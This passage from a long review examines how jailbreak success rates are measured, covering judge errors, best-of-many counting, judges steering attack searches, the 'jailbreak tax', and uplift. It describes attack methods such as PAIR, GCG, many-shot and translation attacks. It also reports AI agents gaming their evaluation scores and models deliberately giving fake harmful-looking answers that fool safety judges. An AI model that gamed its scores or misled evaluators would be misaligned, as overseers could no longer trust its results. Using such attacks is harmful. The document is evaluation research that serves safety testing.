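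*A Coin Flip for Safety* re-ranked its attacks with a simpler correction, multiplying each measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. For system B, precision is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the corrected rate is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, while the true rate is 0.50. The missing 0.05 comes from harmful replies that the judge didn't flag. This method gives TPR × α, so its result is too low unless the judge catches every harmful reply. For system A it turns 0.46 into 0.38, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. A better correction would have been hard, because the paper's labels didn't identify the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. The corrected rates are best read as lower estimates, and the new ranking relies on the judge missing about the same share of harmful replies under every attack.

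Correcting for both kinds of error can also raise a rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack carried out over a long conversation, reports an average success rate of 0.706. It applies the full formula with a false positive rate of 0.12 and a miss rate of 0.15, and reports a corrected rate of roughly 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.73. But (0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) is 0.80. The paper's counts from its comparison with human labels, 15 false alarms among 157 harmless replies and 18 misses among 122 harmful ones, would give 0.81. Either result would mean that the judge's success rate was too low, but there is reason to doubt this because the same judge also guided the attack as it ran.

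### Counting the best of many attempts

The formula so far assumes one reply per request. Many attacks draw dozens or hundreds, and their published rates measure best-of-*K* success. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack that works once in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.01) has a success rate of 98% if it gets 392 tries at each request (*K* = 392).

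The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Huang and colleagues proposed breaking a model by changing only its sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses each word. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, against 0.31 for the string-searching attack GCG. They drew eight replies under each of 49 settings for their own method, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. They ran GCG's search for 500 steps and drew a single reply. The 0.89 therefore measures how often the best of 392 replies passes, while the 0.31 measures how often a single reply does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced during its search.

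They then reran the sampling experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single reply stayed around 0.2 under nearly all settings, rising only at the most random ones. The best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. The same average of 0.2 can come from very different situations. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, 49 attempts per request still succeed on only 20. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, 49 attempts succeed on practically all of them. More random settings moved the model from something like the first situation towards the second, because fewer requests had no chance of success, even though success became less likely for many.

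This raises the question of whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that sent the plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. On Llama 2 7B, with sampling set to be very random, the plain requests reached a success rate of 0.83. The best attack in the original study reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, a comparison that gives an attack 50 attempts and the baseline one can't show that the attack's wording made the difference.

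#### False alarms accumulate too

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, and these errors are independent, then after 392 attempts per request the judge will have flagged at least one reply to 98% of the requests. The measured success rate will be 98%, even though no attack succeeded. The table gives the measured rate for such a model under the same assumption.

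| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 392 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 63% |

The last column matches the most attempts Best-of-N made in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. With that many attempts, a judge could be right about 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless replies and still report that most requests had succeeded. To be 95% confident that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 replies labeled harmless without one false alarm. The validation sets described so far hold a few hundred or a few thousand.

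The table is close to a worst case because real errors are not independent. A judge that misreads one reply to a request will probably misread similar ones. If all its mistakes fell on the same 1% of requests, the measured rate would stay at 1% however many attempts the attacker made. Judges' accuracy varies a lot between requests, so the measured rate falls somewhere between these extremes. Researchers can find out where only by having people check replies after the best-of-*K* selection.

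Some of the 0.83 in the resampling result may also be false alarms, because very random settings produce more incoherent text. Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in that part of their argument to isolate the effect of counting. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, both real successes and false alarms accumulated.

### Requests that break no policy

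A success rate can be too high even if the judge correctly recognises every reply that complies with a request, because some test requests are harmless to answer. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. Sent once each without an attack, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in a few categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to check whether the models were really that unsafe. Several in the adult-content category asked for things that no reasonable reading of the policies forbids a model to provide, such as tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

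They compared each of the ten requests about political activity with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues did their study. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly would not in two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests began with "Can you" and named no candidate, policy or audience, so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. Llama 3 often replied with generic templates or asked for more details, but it refused the one request that was a clear violation.

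A model that complied with all ten requests in this category would have a true success rate of about 10% if none of the borderline requests counts, and about 80% if all of them do. Chu and colleagues reported a rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Their classification is also a judgement and covers only ten requests, but they give reasons for each one that a reader can check.

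Badly chosen requests also distort comparisons between kinds of harm. If the adult-content requests are mild and the hate-speech requests are extreme, a model will seem more vulnerable on adult content, whatever its real weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Drawing the requests from what users send would make the comparison meaningful, though the comparison would then describe the model in ordinary use.

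### When the judge steers the attack

All the arithmetic above assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed while the attack runs. Many attacks break this assumption because they use a judge to guide the search. The attacker tries an input, the judge scores the reply, and the attacker keeps the changes that raise the score. A change can raise the score by making the reply more harmful or by making the judge more likely to misread it. The search keeps both kinds of change, and against a well-defended model, causing a misreading may be easier than getting a more harmful reply. Researchers call it reward hacking when a search raises a score without achieving the goal the score stands for.

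*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes attacks that accumulate a judge's chance errors from attacks that make those errors more frequent. Best-of-N collects false positives at whatever rate the judge produces them, while GCG-REINFORCE follows the judge's verdicts and can increase that rate. When it does, a false positive rate measured beforehand on ordinary replies no longer applies to the replies the search finds, and using it in the correction formula gives the wrong answer. The corrected figure of 0.80 for *ATTCK-R* has this problem.

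*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a harmless example from outside attack research, in which agents rewrite their own instructions to improve a judge's score. One agent, whose job was to find defects, picked up phrasing that the judge favoured. Its score rose, but its precision in finding defects didn't change. The agent broke no rules and used no special access.

In jailbreak research, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with automated searches and human testers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They found that automated judges were open to reward hacking, so they checked every attack by hand to make sure it didn't just exploit the scoring. The success rates were still high after this check, which shows that a search guided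 by a judge's score can still find attacks that work.

Other teams have tested for reward hacking by scoring the finished attack with a judge that wasn't used in the search. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) guided its search with StrongREJECT and rescored the results with HarmBench's classifier. Its method still beat an earlier one on seven of eight target models and tied on the eighth. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trained an attacker on a judge's scores and found substantial agreement between the automated scores and human ratings. Both results are reassuring, but the human ratings are stronger evidence because automated judges tend to share mistakes, and attacks optimized against one may also fool another.

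In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer guided the search, and five models from five companies then re-judged each apparent success. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges agreed. The study had previously used three judges, but one confirmed 99% to 100% of the apparent successes it reviewed, so it filtered out almost nothing.

The problem is more serious when developers train an attacker on the judge's verdicts, because the training reinforces attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that some automated attackers assume the success signal is correct. In one experiment, the researchers trained a replacement judge to agree more closely with the existing one. Agreement improved, but the rewards were still not correct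 on a set of off-target replies that the researchers had reviewed themselves. They have not yet measured how a better judge would affect the attacker's training.

### AI agents as attack researchers

Since early 2026, researchers have also given the whole job of inventing attacks to AI agents, which write code, run it, read the score and try again. *Claudini* (2026) gives the clearest account of agents gaming their score. The agents had to improve algorithms that search for attack strings, and their score measured how close a model came to producing a prescribed text. A program computed this score, with no judge of harmfulness involved.

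In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 made real improvements for about 95 versions and then started to game the evaluation. Among other things, it exceeded the permitted length of the attack string and began each run from its previous best answer. The score on the training examples improved a lot, but the attack did not work well on examples the agent had never seen.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. It exploited a feature of the task to get an excellent score without a better algorithm. The shortcut also scored well on unseen examples of the same task because they had the same feature, so testing on new examples didn't catch it as it had caught the first kind of gaming. On a different task with a different model, the shortcut did worse than conventionally tuned methods. The researchers told the agent to stop using it and left it out of their main comparison.

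The agents also developed legitimate attack algorithms, the best of which got past a safety filter on 80% of unseen harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. An attack succeeded if the filter labelled a harmful request as safe, which a program can check.

In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrote an attack program over many rounds, and a panel of three language models decided by majority vote which replies were harmful. The panel first used StrongREJECT's instructions. A check against 1,100 human-labelled replies found a precision of only 66.5%, because the panel marked replies as harmful when they merely discussed the topic. New instructions raised precision to 91.3% but lowered recall from 90.6% to 86.0%. Without that check, the agent would have been optimising a score in which perhaps a third of the successes were false.

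The same panel steered the agent and scored the final results. When Gautam and colleagues sent the selected prompts again, each worked only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, which they attribute to randomness in the models' replies. Attempts chosen for their high scores are bound to include some lucky ones. The published success rates come from fresh replies, which removes that luck but not systematic error, because a panel that misjudges a certain kind of reply will misjudge it again. The human labels came from existing collections, so they don't measure the panel's accuracy on replies to the agent's own attacks.

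OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that another AI system reads. Wallace and colleagues say that such agents can cheat in many ways, for example by editing parts of the exchange that a real attacker could not reach. Automatic checks, some of them done by language models, reject these attempts and give them zero reward. Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective, but their assessment was qualitative.

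There is good evidence that AI agents doing attack research sometimes game an automatic score, but no solid estimate of how often they do it by fooling a judge of harmfulness. The closest figures are for AI research in general. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 language models on 38 tasks without instructing them to cheat. The models gamed the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow programming tasks. Inventing jailbreaks for a judge to score seems closer to the open-ended tasks, but nobody has yet run that comparison.

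## Is a harmful-looking answer a correct one?

A judge can correctly decide that a reply complies with a forbidden request even when the reply is worthless because its contents are false. Jailbreak studies rarely find out whether the contents are true, because the researchers don't try the instructions.

### Empty jailbreaks

In 2023 Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. They printed the start of one reply, in which GPT-4 seemed to be explaining how to make a bomb. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result and read the replies to the end. Most were vague or incoherent, and the bomb-making replies contained nothing an attacker could act on. Several other published jailbreaks were similarly "empty", meaning that they stopped the model from refusing but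 got nothing useful out of it.

Souly and colleagues put part of the blame on the requests researchers were using. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. One request in another collection asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists none. A third collection includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be in any model's training data.

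The StrongREJECT benchmark contains 313 requests in six categories that the usage policies of five AI companies all prohibit. About 70% of the requests are original, and all of them were refused by the main developers' latest models at the time. Each has a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour. This makes replies easier to judge and keeps the published data from being dangerous. But it also makes a good answer weak evidence of what a jailbroken model could add to what a search engine already provides.

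A language model grades each reply under the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues later borrowed, rating its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *refused* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75.

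To test this grader, Souly and colleagues ran 17 attacks on four models and hired five labellers to rate 1,361 of the replies. Developers had trained one of the models, Dolphin, not to refuse, so some replies were thoroughly harmful. The table compares several judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

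| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| The judge used in the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
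| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The keyword search rated replies too high by almost half the scale and tended to rank the attacks in reverse order. HarmBench's classifier, released at about the same time as StrongREJECT, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT did much better in this test than in the one by Schwinn and colleagues, who found that most of the replies it flagged were harmless. But they looked only at flagged replies, while this test also counted the many plain failures that StrongREJECT recognised.

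Souly and colleagues then ran 37 attacks on the full set of requests. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, and the better of them reached 0.74. The strongest attacks were PAIR and one in which a second language model argues for the request. Picking the highest-scoring attack for each request raised the average to at least 0.95 on all three models tested, though taking the best of 37 scores also favors responses that the grader mistakenly scored too high.

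Most of the attacks did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but worse at answering. A low score on an ordinary model could come from refusals or from worse answers, so they ran two tests in which willingness didn't matter. In one, they used each of the 37 attacks to send the 313 requests to Dolphin, a model that answers such requests without a jailbreak. In the other, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions with the attacks applied. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the scores most. The MMLU result is better evidence because MMLU has an answer key, whereas the Dolphin result depends on StrongREJECT's own grader.

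Researchers still use StrongREJECT widely, both to judge replies and to guide automated attacks, but it has drawn several criticisms. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedBench*, examined 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that existing evaluations lack criteria specific to each request. This applies to StrongREJECT, which rates every reply for the same two qualities. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, collected unambiguously harmful requests, such as questions about building chemical or nuclear weapons. They found it harder to get harmful answers to these than to StrongREJECT's requests. A success rate on StrongREJECT may therefore overstate an attacker's chances with the most dangerous requests.

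Grading answers on whether they are "convincing" is a poor test of correctness, because a detailed, confident and false answer gets full marks unless the grader knows it is false.

### Marking answers against a key

Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions that have an answer key. Because the questions were harmless, the researchers could also measure how well a model answered them when it wasn't refusing. With harmful questions, outside researchers usually can't see what a model would have answered without its safeguards, so they can't tell whether a bad answer was caused by the jailbreak or was the best the model could do.

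They used 1,000 grade-school word problems from a collection called GSM8K and competition problems from a harder one called MATH. They also used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, a set of four-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They brought about the refusals in three ways:

- **Standing instructions.** A system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation, told the model not to answer questions on the subject. Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems, but the smaller 8B version refused only 69.5%.
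- **Refusal training.** This made both the 8B and 70B models refuse about 95% of the problems.
- **Rewording.** They made the problems sound dangerous, so that a model's existing safety training would cause it to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these.

Nikolić and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the problems, replacing ordinary objects with sinister ones and keeping the numbers. For example, "1 + 1" might become "1 bomb + 1 bomb". They called the result EvilMath. Rewording can also make a problem confusing, so they made a control set, UnicornMath, with unicorns and magic potions instead of bombs. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

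Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original grade-school problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions, which contain nothing a model should refuse. Without this control, Nikolić and colleagues would have attributed the drop in accuracy from rewording to the jailbreaks.

They also checked whether refusal training had made the models worse in general. On social science and humanities questions, the 8B model scored 83.6% before they trained it to refuse mathematics and 84.6% afterwards.

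#### The formula

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model gets right. JailUtil is the share of right answers among the questions that the jailbroken model does answer. (The paper at one point describes a successful jailbreak as one that yields a correct answer, but then JailUtil would always be 100%. The formula makes sense only if any answer in the required format counts.)

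Suppose a model normally solves 90% of 1,000 problems. One attack gets it to answer 800 of them, and 360 of the answers are right. JailUtil is 360/800, or 45%, and the tax is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%. Another attack gets only 400 answers, but 360 of those are also right, so JailUtil is 90% and the tax is zero. Both attacks produce the same number of right answers, although the first has twice the success rate, and an answer from the second is twice as likely to be right.

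BaseUtil covers all the questions, while JailUtil covers only those the attack got the model to answer, so an attack that works mostly on easy questions will seem to reduce accuracy less than it really does. The percentages are also hard to compare across tests, because guessing earns more points on some than on others. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 79.2% of the WMDP questions right, and by guessing it would still get 25%, a tax of 68%. On word problems a confused model can score close to zero, so the tax can approach 100%.

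### How much accuracy the attacks cost

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. Two undo the refusals directly, by adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt or by retraining the model to answer again. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with up to 200 example exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that makes the model begin by agreeing. MultiJail translates the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. PAIR, in these tests, used GPT-4o-mini to reword the question, and TAP builds on PAIR by trying more rewordings.

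PAIR reduced accuracy the most, cutting Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the grade-school problems by up to 91% (the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 92%). The model normally solves 93.9% of these problems, so a 91% reduction leaves it right on about 8% of those it answers. The contrary system prompt did not reduce accuracy on either the mathematics or the biology questions, and retraining and the many-shot attack reduced it only a little. The refusals had therefore not destroyed the model's ability to answer, and the losses came from the way the other attacks worked.

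In one example, a model under the many-shot attack was asked to compare the earnings of two workers over 20 shipments. It didn't refuse, and it showed its full working. But partway through, it divided the shipments between pay rates for no reason, and it got 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge checking whether the reply was specific and convincing would have found little wrong with it.

An attack's success rate did not usefully predict its tax. GCG and TAP, for instance, succeeded about equally often on the grade-school problems but had very different taxes. The tax was no smaller for larger models. On the biology questions, the attacks that succeeded most often against Llama 3.1 405B also tended to reduce its accuracy the most. The tax also did not grow with the difficulty of the problem. On the hardest level of MATH, PAIR removed over 80% of the 70B model's accuracy and TAP and MultiJail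 over 40%, but PAIR and TAP both removed even more on the grade-school set.

The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku is the closest to a real jailbreak, because the model's refusals came from Anthropic's safety training. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the EvilMath problems. The largest drop in accuracy from any attack was 26%.

#### PAIR as the best attack and the worst

Souly and colleagues found that PAIR was one of the few attacks that really work, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of answers the most. Both results could be right. PAIR rewrites the request, which can ruin a word problem by dropping or changing a number, whereas a request for instructions can change a good deal and still be for the same thing. Or StrongREJECT's grader may have given high scores to convincing but wrong answers. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation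 is correct, because StrongREJECT has no answer key.

Nikolić and colleagues anticipated the problem with rewriting. They ran a second version of PAIR with instructions to change only the text around the question, and gave TAP a similar instruction. The model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest problems under TAP, so altered questions are unlikely to explain the whole jailbreak tax, unless GPT-4o-mini often ignored the instruction.

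### From school mathematics to dangerous tasks

People jailbreak models to get help with tasks that are harder to grade than word problems. There is some reason to expect jailbreaks to lower accuracy on those tasks too. Many technical procedures, like word problems, take several steps, and one mistake ruins the result. Some attacks also lowered accuracy on the biology questions, which test recall instead of reasoning.

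But help with a real task often can't be marked simply right or wrong, as the answer to a mathematics problem can. Instructions with one bad step may be useless, or the reader may notice the mistake and correct it. Most of the experiments also used models that had only just been trained to refuse one harmless subject, and the loss of accuracy may be larger or smaller when an attack has to overcome a developer's full safety training. The 26% loss on Claude is the only evidence from that setting, and it comes from one small model solving reworded arithmetic. Nikolić and colleagues would like developers to give researchers versions of their models without safeguards, so that they can measure the tax on harmful tasks that can be reliably checked, for instance in cybersecurity.

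The models were also much weaker than those available now. All three Llama models belong to the same generation, so the finding that size doesn't help is weak evidence about later models. A model that reasons at length before answering might recover from a distracting prompt, which would make the tax smaller.

*AgentHarm* (2024) provides some evidence that jailbreaks can leave a model's abilities intact on openly harmful tasks. It tests agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to carry out a task over several steps. The score depends partly on how capably the agent does the task, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly doesn't get full credit. According to Nikolić and colleagues, *AgentHarm* found that jailbreaking caused little loss of ability. However, *AgentHarm* tried only one attack and relied on a language model to score subjective qualities, such as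 whether a phishing email was persuasive.

This fits with the jailbreak tax, because some attacks in that study also barely reduced accuracy. An attacker can choose the attack, so an average over attacks understates the danger. But the attacks that preserved accuracy all had drawbacks. Retraining requires the ability to train the model, and the contrary instruction only works for someone who can edit the system prompt. The many-shot attack needs neither, but it succeeded on under 20% of the biology questions when the 70B model had been told not to answer them. In these experiments, an attacker limited to typing prompts usually had to give up either reliability or accuracy.

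Some answers can do harm without being correct. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *The Deception Problem* that a jailbroken GPT-4o was as effective at increasing people's belief in conspiracy theories as at decreasing it. The researchers measured the effect on people, so they didn't need a judge to decide whether the replies were harmful. The result doesn't rule out a jailbreak tax (a loss of ability caused by the jailbreak), since persuading people of a theory may be easier than talking them out of it. But a propagandist wants persuasive falsehoods, so it would be a mistake to count a jailbreak that produces them as empty.

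### Invented answers

A language model can produce false statements that read like true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations of some kind. Their examples include a model that is asked for hateful text and argues against hatred, one that starts on the request but drifts to another subject, one that repeats itself incoherently, and one that gives plausible instructions that contradict the facts.

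BabyBLUE is a stricter evaluation built as a series of filters. HarmBench's classifier must first flag a reply, and then a language model without safety training, which reasons through its verdict, must flag it too. The reply must also be coherent. The remaining checks depend on the request. For example, the system runs malicious code in an isolated environment to see whether it works, and compares chemical or biological claims with reference answers from human experts.

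Mei and colleagues tested BabyBLUE on 100 requests, 65 new and 35 adapted from HarmBench. On Vicuna 7B, the average success rate over seven attacks and the plain request was 70% by a keyword search, 49% by HarmBench's classifier and just under 24% by BabyBLUE. The drop between the last two rates doesn't by itself show that BabyBLUE's extra filters removed the right replies. BabyBLUE counts a reply as a success only if HarmBench's classifier has already flagged it, so its rate couldn't have been higher than HarmBench's.

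Human experts read 200 replies and judged 90 of them harmful. HarmBench's classifier flagged 110, including 40 false alarms, and BabyBLUE flagged 79, including 11 false alarms. BabyBLUE's extra filters thus removed 29 false alarms and lost only two harmful replies. But BabyBLUE undercounted the successes (79 instead of 90) because it also missed the 20 harmful replies that HarmBench's classifier had missed. The experts' verdicts don't show how many of the false alarms contained wrong facts and how many failed in some other way.

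Another limitation of BabyBLUE is that its fact-checker relies on the judge model's own knowledge when no expert has written a reference answer. If the judge and the target model make the same factual error, the judge will mark it as correct.

#### Do models have the knowledge at all?

In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much models know about crime, independently of jailbreaks. They drew questions from professional manuals and underground forums on three subjects: drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

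The models did badly by most measures. Their answers to open questions contained between 17% and 28% of the expected keywords. They answered 62% to 67% of true-or-false questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers asked each four-choice question three times with the options shuffled, and the models got 41% to 62% of these questions right all three times, depending on the model and settings.

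Yan and colleagues also counted the four-choice questions that a model got right at least once in three tries. They took the result, 82% to 84%, as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge, but guessing explains most of it. Three random guesses at a four-choice question have a 58% chance of including the right answer, so a model that knew 55% of the answers and guessed at the rest would get about 81% right at least once.

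The low scores on open questions are also hard to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than GPT-4o, a much stronger model in general. This may be because keyword counts don't measure knowledge well, or because GPT-4o declined to answer more often. Newer models may also know more. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only on a sample of the four-choice questions, and it answered 67% to 70% of them correctly all three times. The study supports the claim that a high success rate on older models didn't imply matching criminal expertise, but it can't support the same claim about models released since.

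The study's stronger evidence is about the judges. Yan and colleagues wrote 50 accurate harmful answers by hand, then replaced more and more of the facts with made-up ones while keeping the menacing tone. The same four models judged the results, using five sets of instructions from earlier jailbreak papers. When a quarter to three-quarters of the facts were replaced, the judges flagged only slightly fewer answers. When all of them were replaced, 13 of the 20 combinations of model and instructions still flagged at least 80% of the answers. One set of instructions led every model to flag at least 98%.

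Whether it is a mistake to count a harmful-looking but incorrect answer as a successful attack depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Under many judging instructions, an attack succeeds if the reply breaks a policy, and a reply that explains how to build a bomb does so even if the bomb wouldn't work. A developer who wants to know whether refusal training held up should count that reply as a failure of the training. But a count of policy-breaking replies can't show that the model gave an attacker anything dangerous, and researchers often report one success rate as if it measured both.

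### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The wrong answers discussed so far were accidental, but some are deliberate. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (ICLR 2026) describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers designed to sound harmful but not work. More capable models do this more convincingly.

According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests from collections including ClearHarm in the main experiments. They told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once and had to give one up. It could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a false answer, and the instructions included an example of each. Many leading models chose the false answer. Grok 3 rarely did, while Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 often did. Neither the type of training, the use of reasoning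 nor a general tendency to lie explained the differences.

To test eight automated judges, the researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws, then removed the refusals. The judges counted more of these fakes as successful jailbreaks when a more capable model had written them. StrongREJECT's instructions failed even with GPT-5-mini as the grader. LlamaGuard accepted the fewest fakes, but only because it also misses many genuinely harmful answers.

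If models fake answers in practice, measured success rates will tend to rise as models improve, even if the real danger doesn't. These experiments don't show how often models fake answers under an ordinary jailbreak, because both suggested the false answer to the model. A model that picks an option from a list might never have come up with it unprompted.

The researchers had more success with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones by reading a model's internal activity. On three open models, it flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers and fewer than 5% of replies to everyday requests. That comparison doesn't show whether the probe can separate fake harmful answers from genuine ones, which is what a tester needs. EvilMath allows a fairer test because the answer key shows which answers are wrong. There, Papernotes reports an F1 score, which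 combines precision and recall, of over 0.75 for the probe on the larger models. But it also reports an average of only 0.49 in a comparison with GPT-5, which scored 0.47 by reading the model's written reasoning. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Developers could also have a model give fake answers as a defence. When the same researchers instructed a model to give decoy answers, an automated search for jailbreaks selected replies that HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful, but the probe classed 96% of them as fakes. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) builds decoys into a model's training. In its tests, StrongREJECT, HarmBench's classifier and two other judges flagged the decoys about as often as truly harmful answers, although the judges agreed with each other less about the decoys. Such a defence could make a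 model safer while leaving its measured attack success rate as high as before, so anyone choosing between defences by that rate would overlook it.

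## Does a correct answer give an attacker real help?

A jailbroken model can answer a dangerous question correctly and still leave the person who asked no closer to doing harm. The answer may be easy to find elsewhere, or the person may lack the skill to use it. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model's help than with other available means. A transcript alone can't establish uplift because it doesn't show what the person would have achieved by those other means.

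A person's uplift is *y*₁ − *y*₀, where *y*₁ is what they achieve with the model and *y*₀ is what they would achieve without it. Nobody can observe both numbers, because someone who has done a task with the model can no longer do it for the first time without it. Researchers therefore divide people into two groups at random, give only one group the model, and subtract the other group's average result from that group's average. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so the difference estimates the average uplift. Uplift can be zero or negative, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term.

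Having experts read the answers doesn't solve this problem. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics a language model that commented on their care plans. Academic physicians later read a sample of the plans without knowing which had been revised with the model's help, and they preferred the revised ones. But physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Like the academic physicians, someone who grades jailbroken replies has only the text to judge by.

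### When the text itself does the harm

Uplift is the wrong test for some requests. Threats and calls for violence do harm when they reach their target or audience. Most people who want to send abuse could write it themselves, so the model's uplift may be close to zero even though it has produced abuse. A judge can tell whether such an attack succeeded by reading the reply.

Instructions for a weapon or a computer break-in are different, because a person still has to carry them out. That may take materials, equipment, practice and luck, which the reply doesn't supply. A fraudulent email falls in between, because it needs no further skill from the sender but does need a recipient who believes it. Collections of test requests usually mix these kinds of harm, so a single success rate averages over replies that are harmful in themselves and replies that may never lead to harm.

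Comparing a model with older tools can still be informative when the output itself is the harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) discusses sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but image models that anyone could download and adapt made it much easier for non-experts. The comparison helps predict how many more such images people will make, but it doesn't affect whether a particular image is harmful.

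### Help compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a general way to assess misuse of open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what society already faces from closed models or from older technology such as web search. An analysis has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
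3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could offset the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

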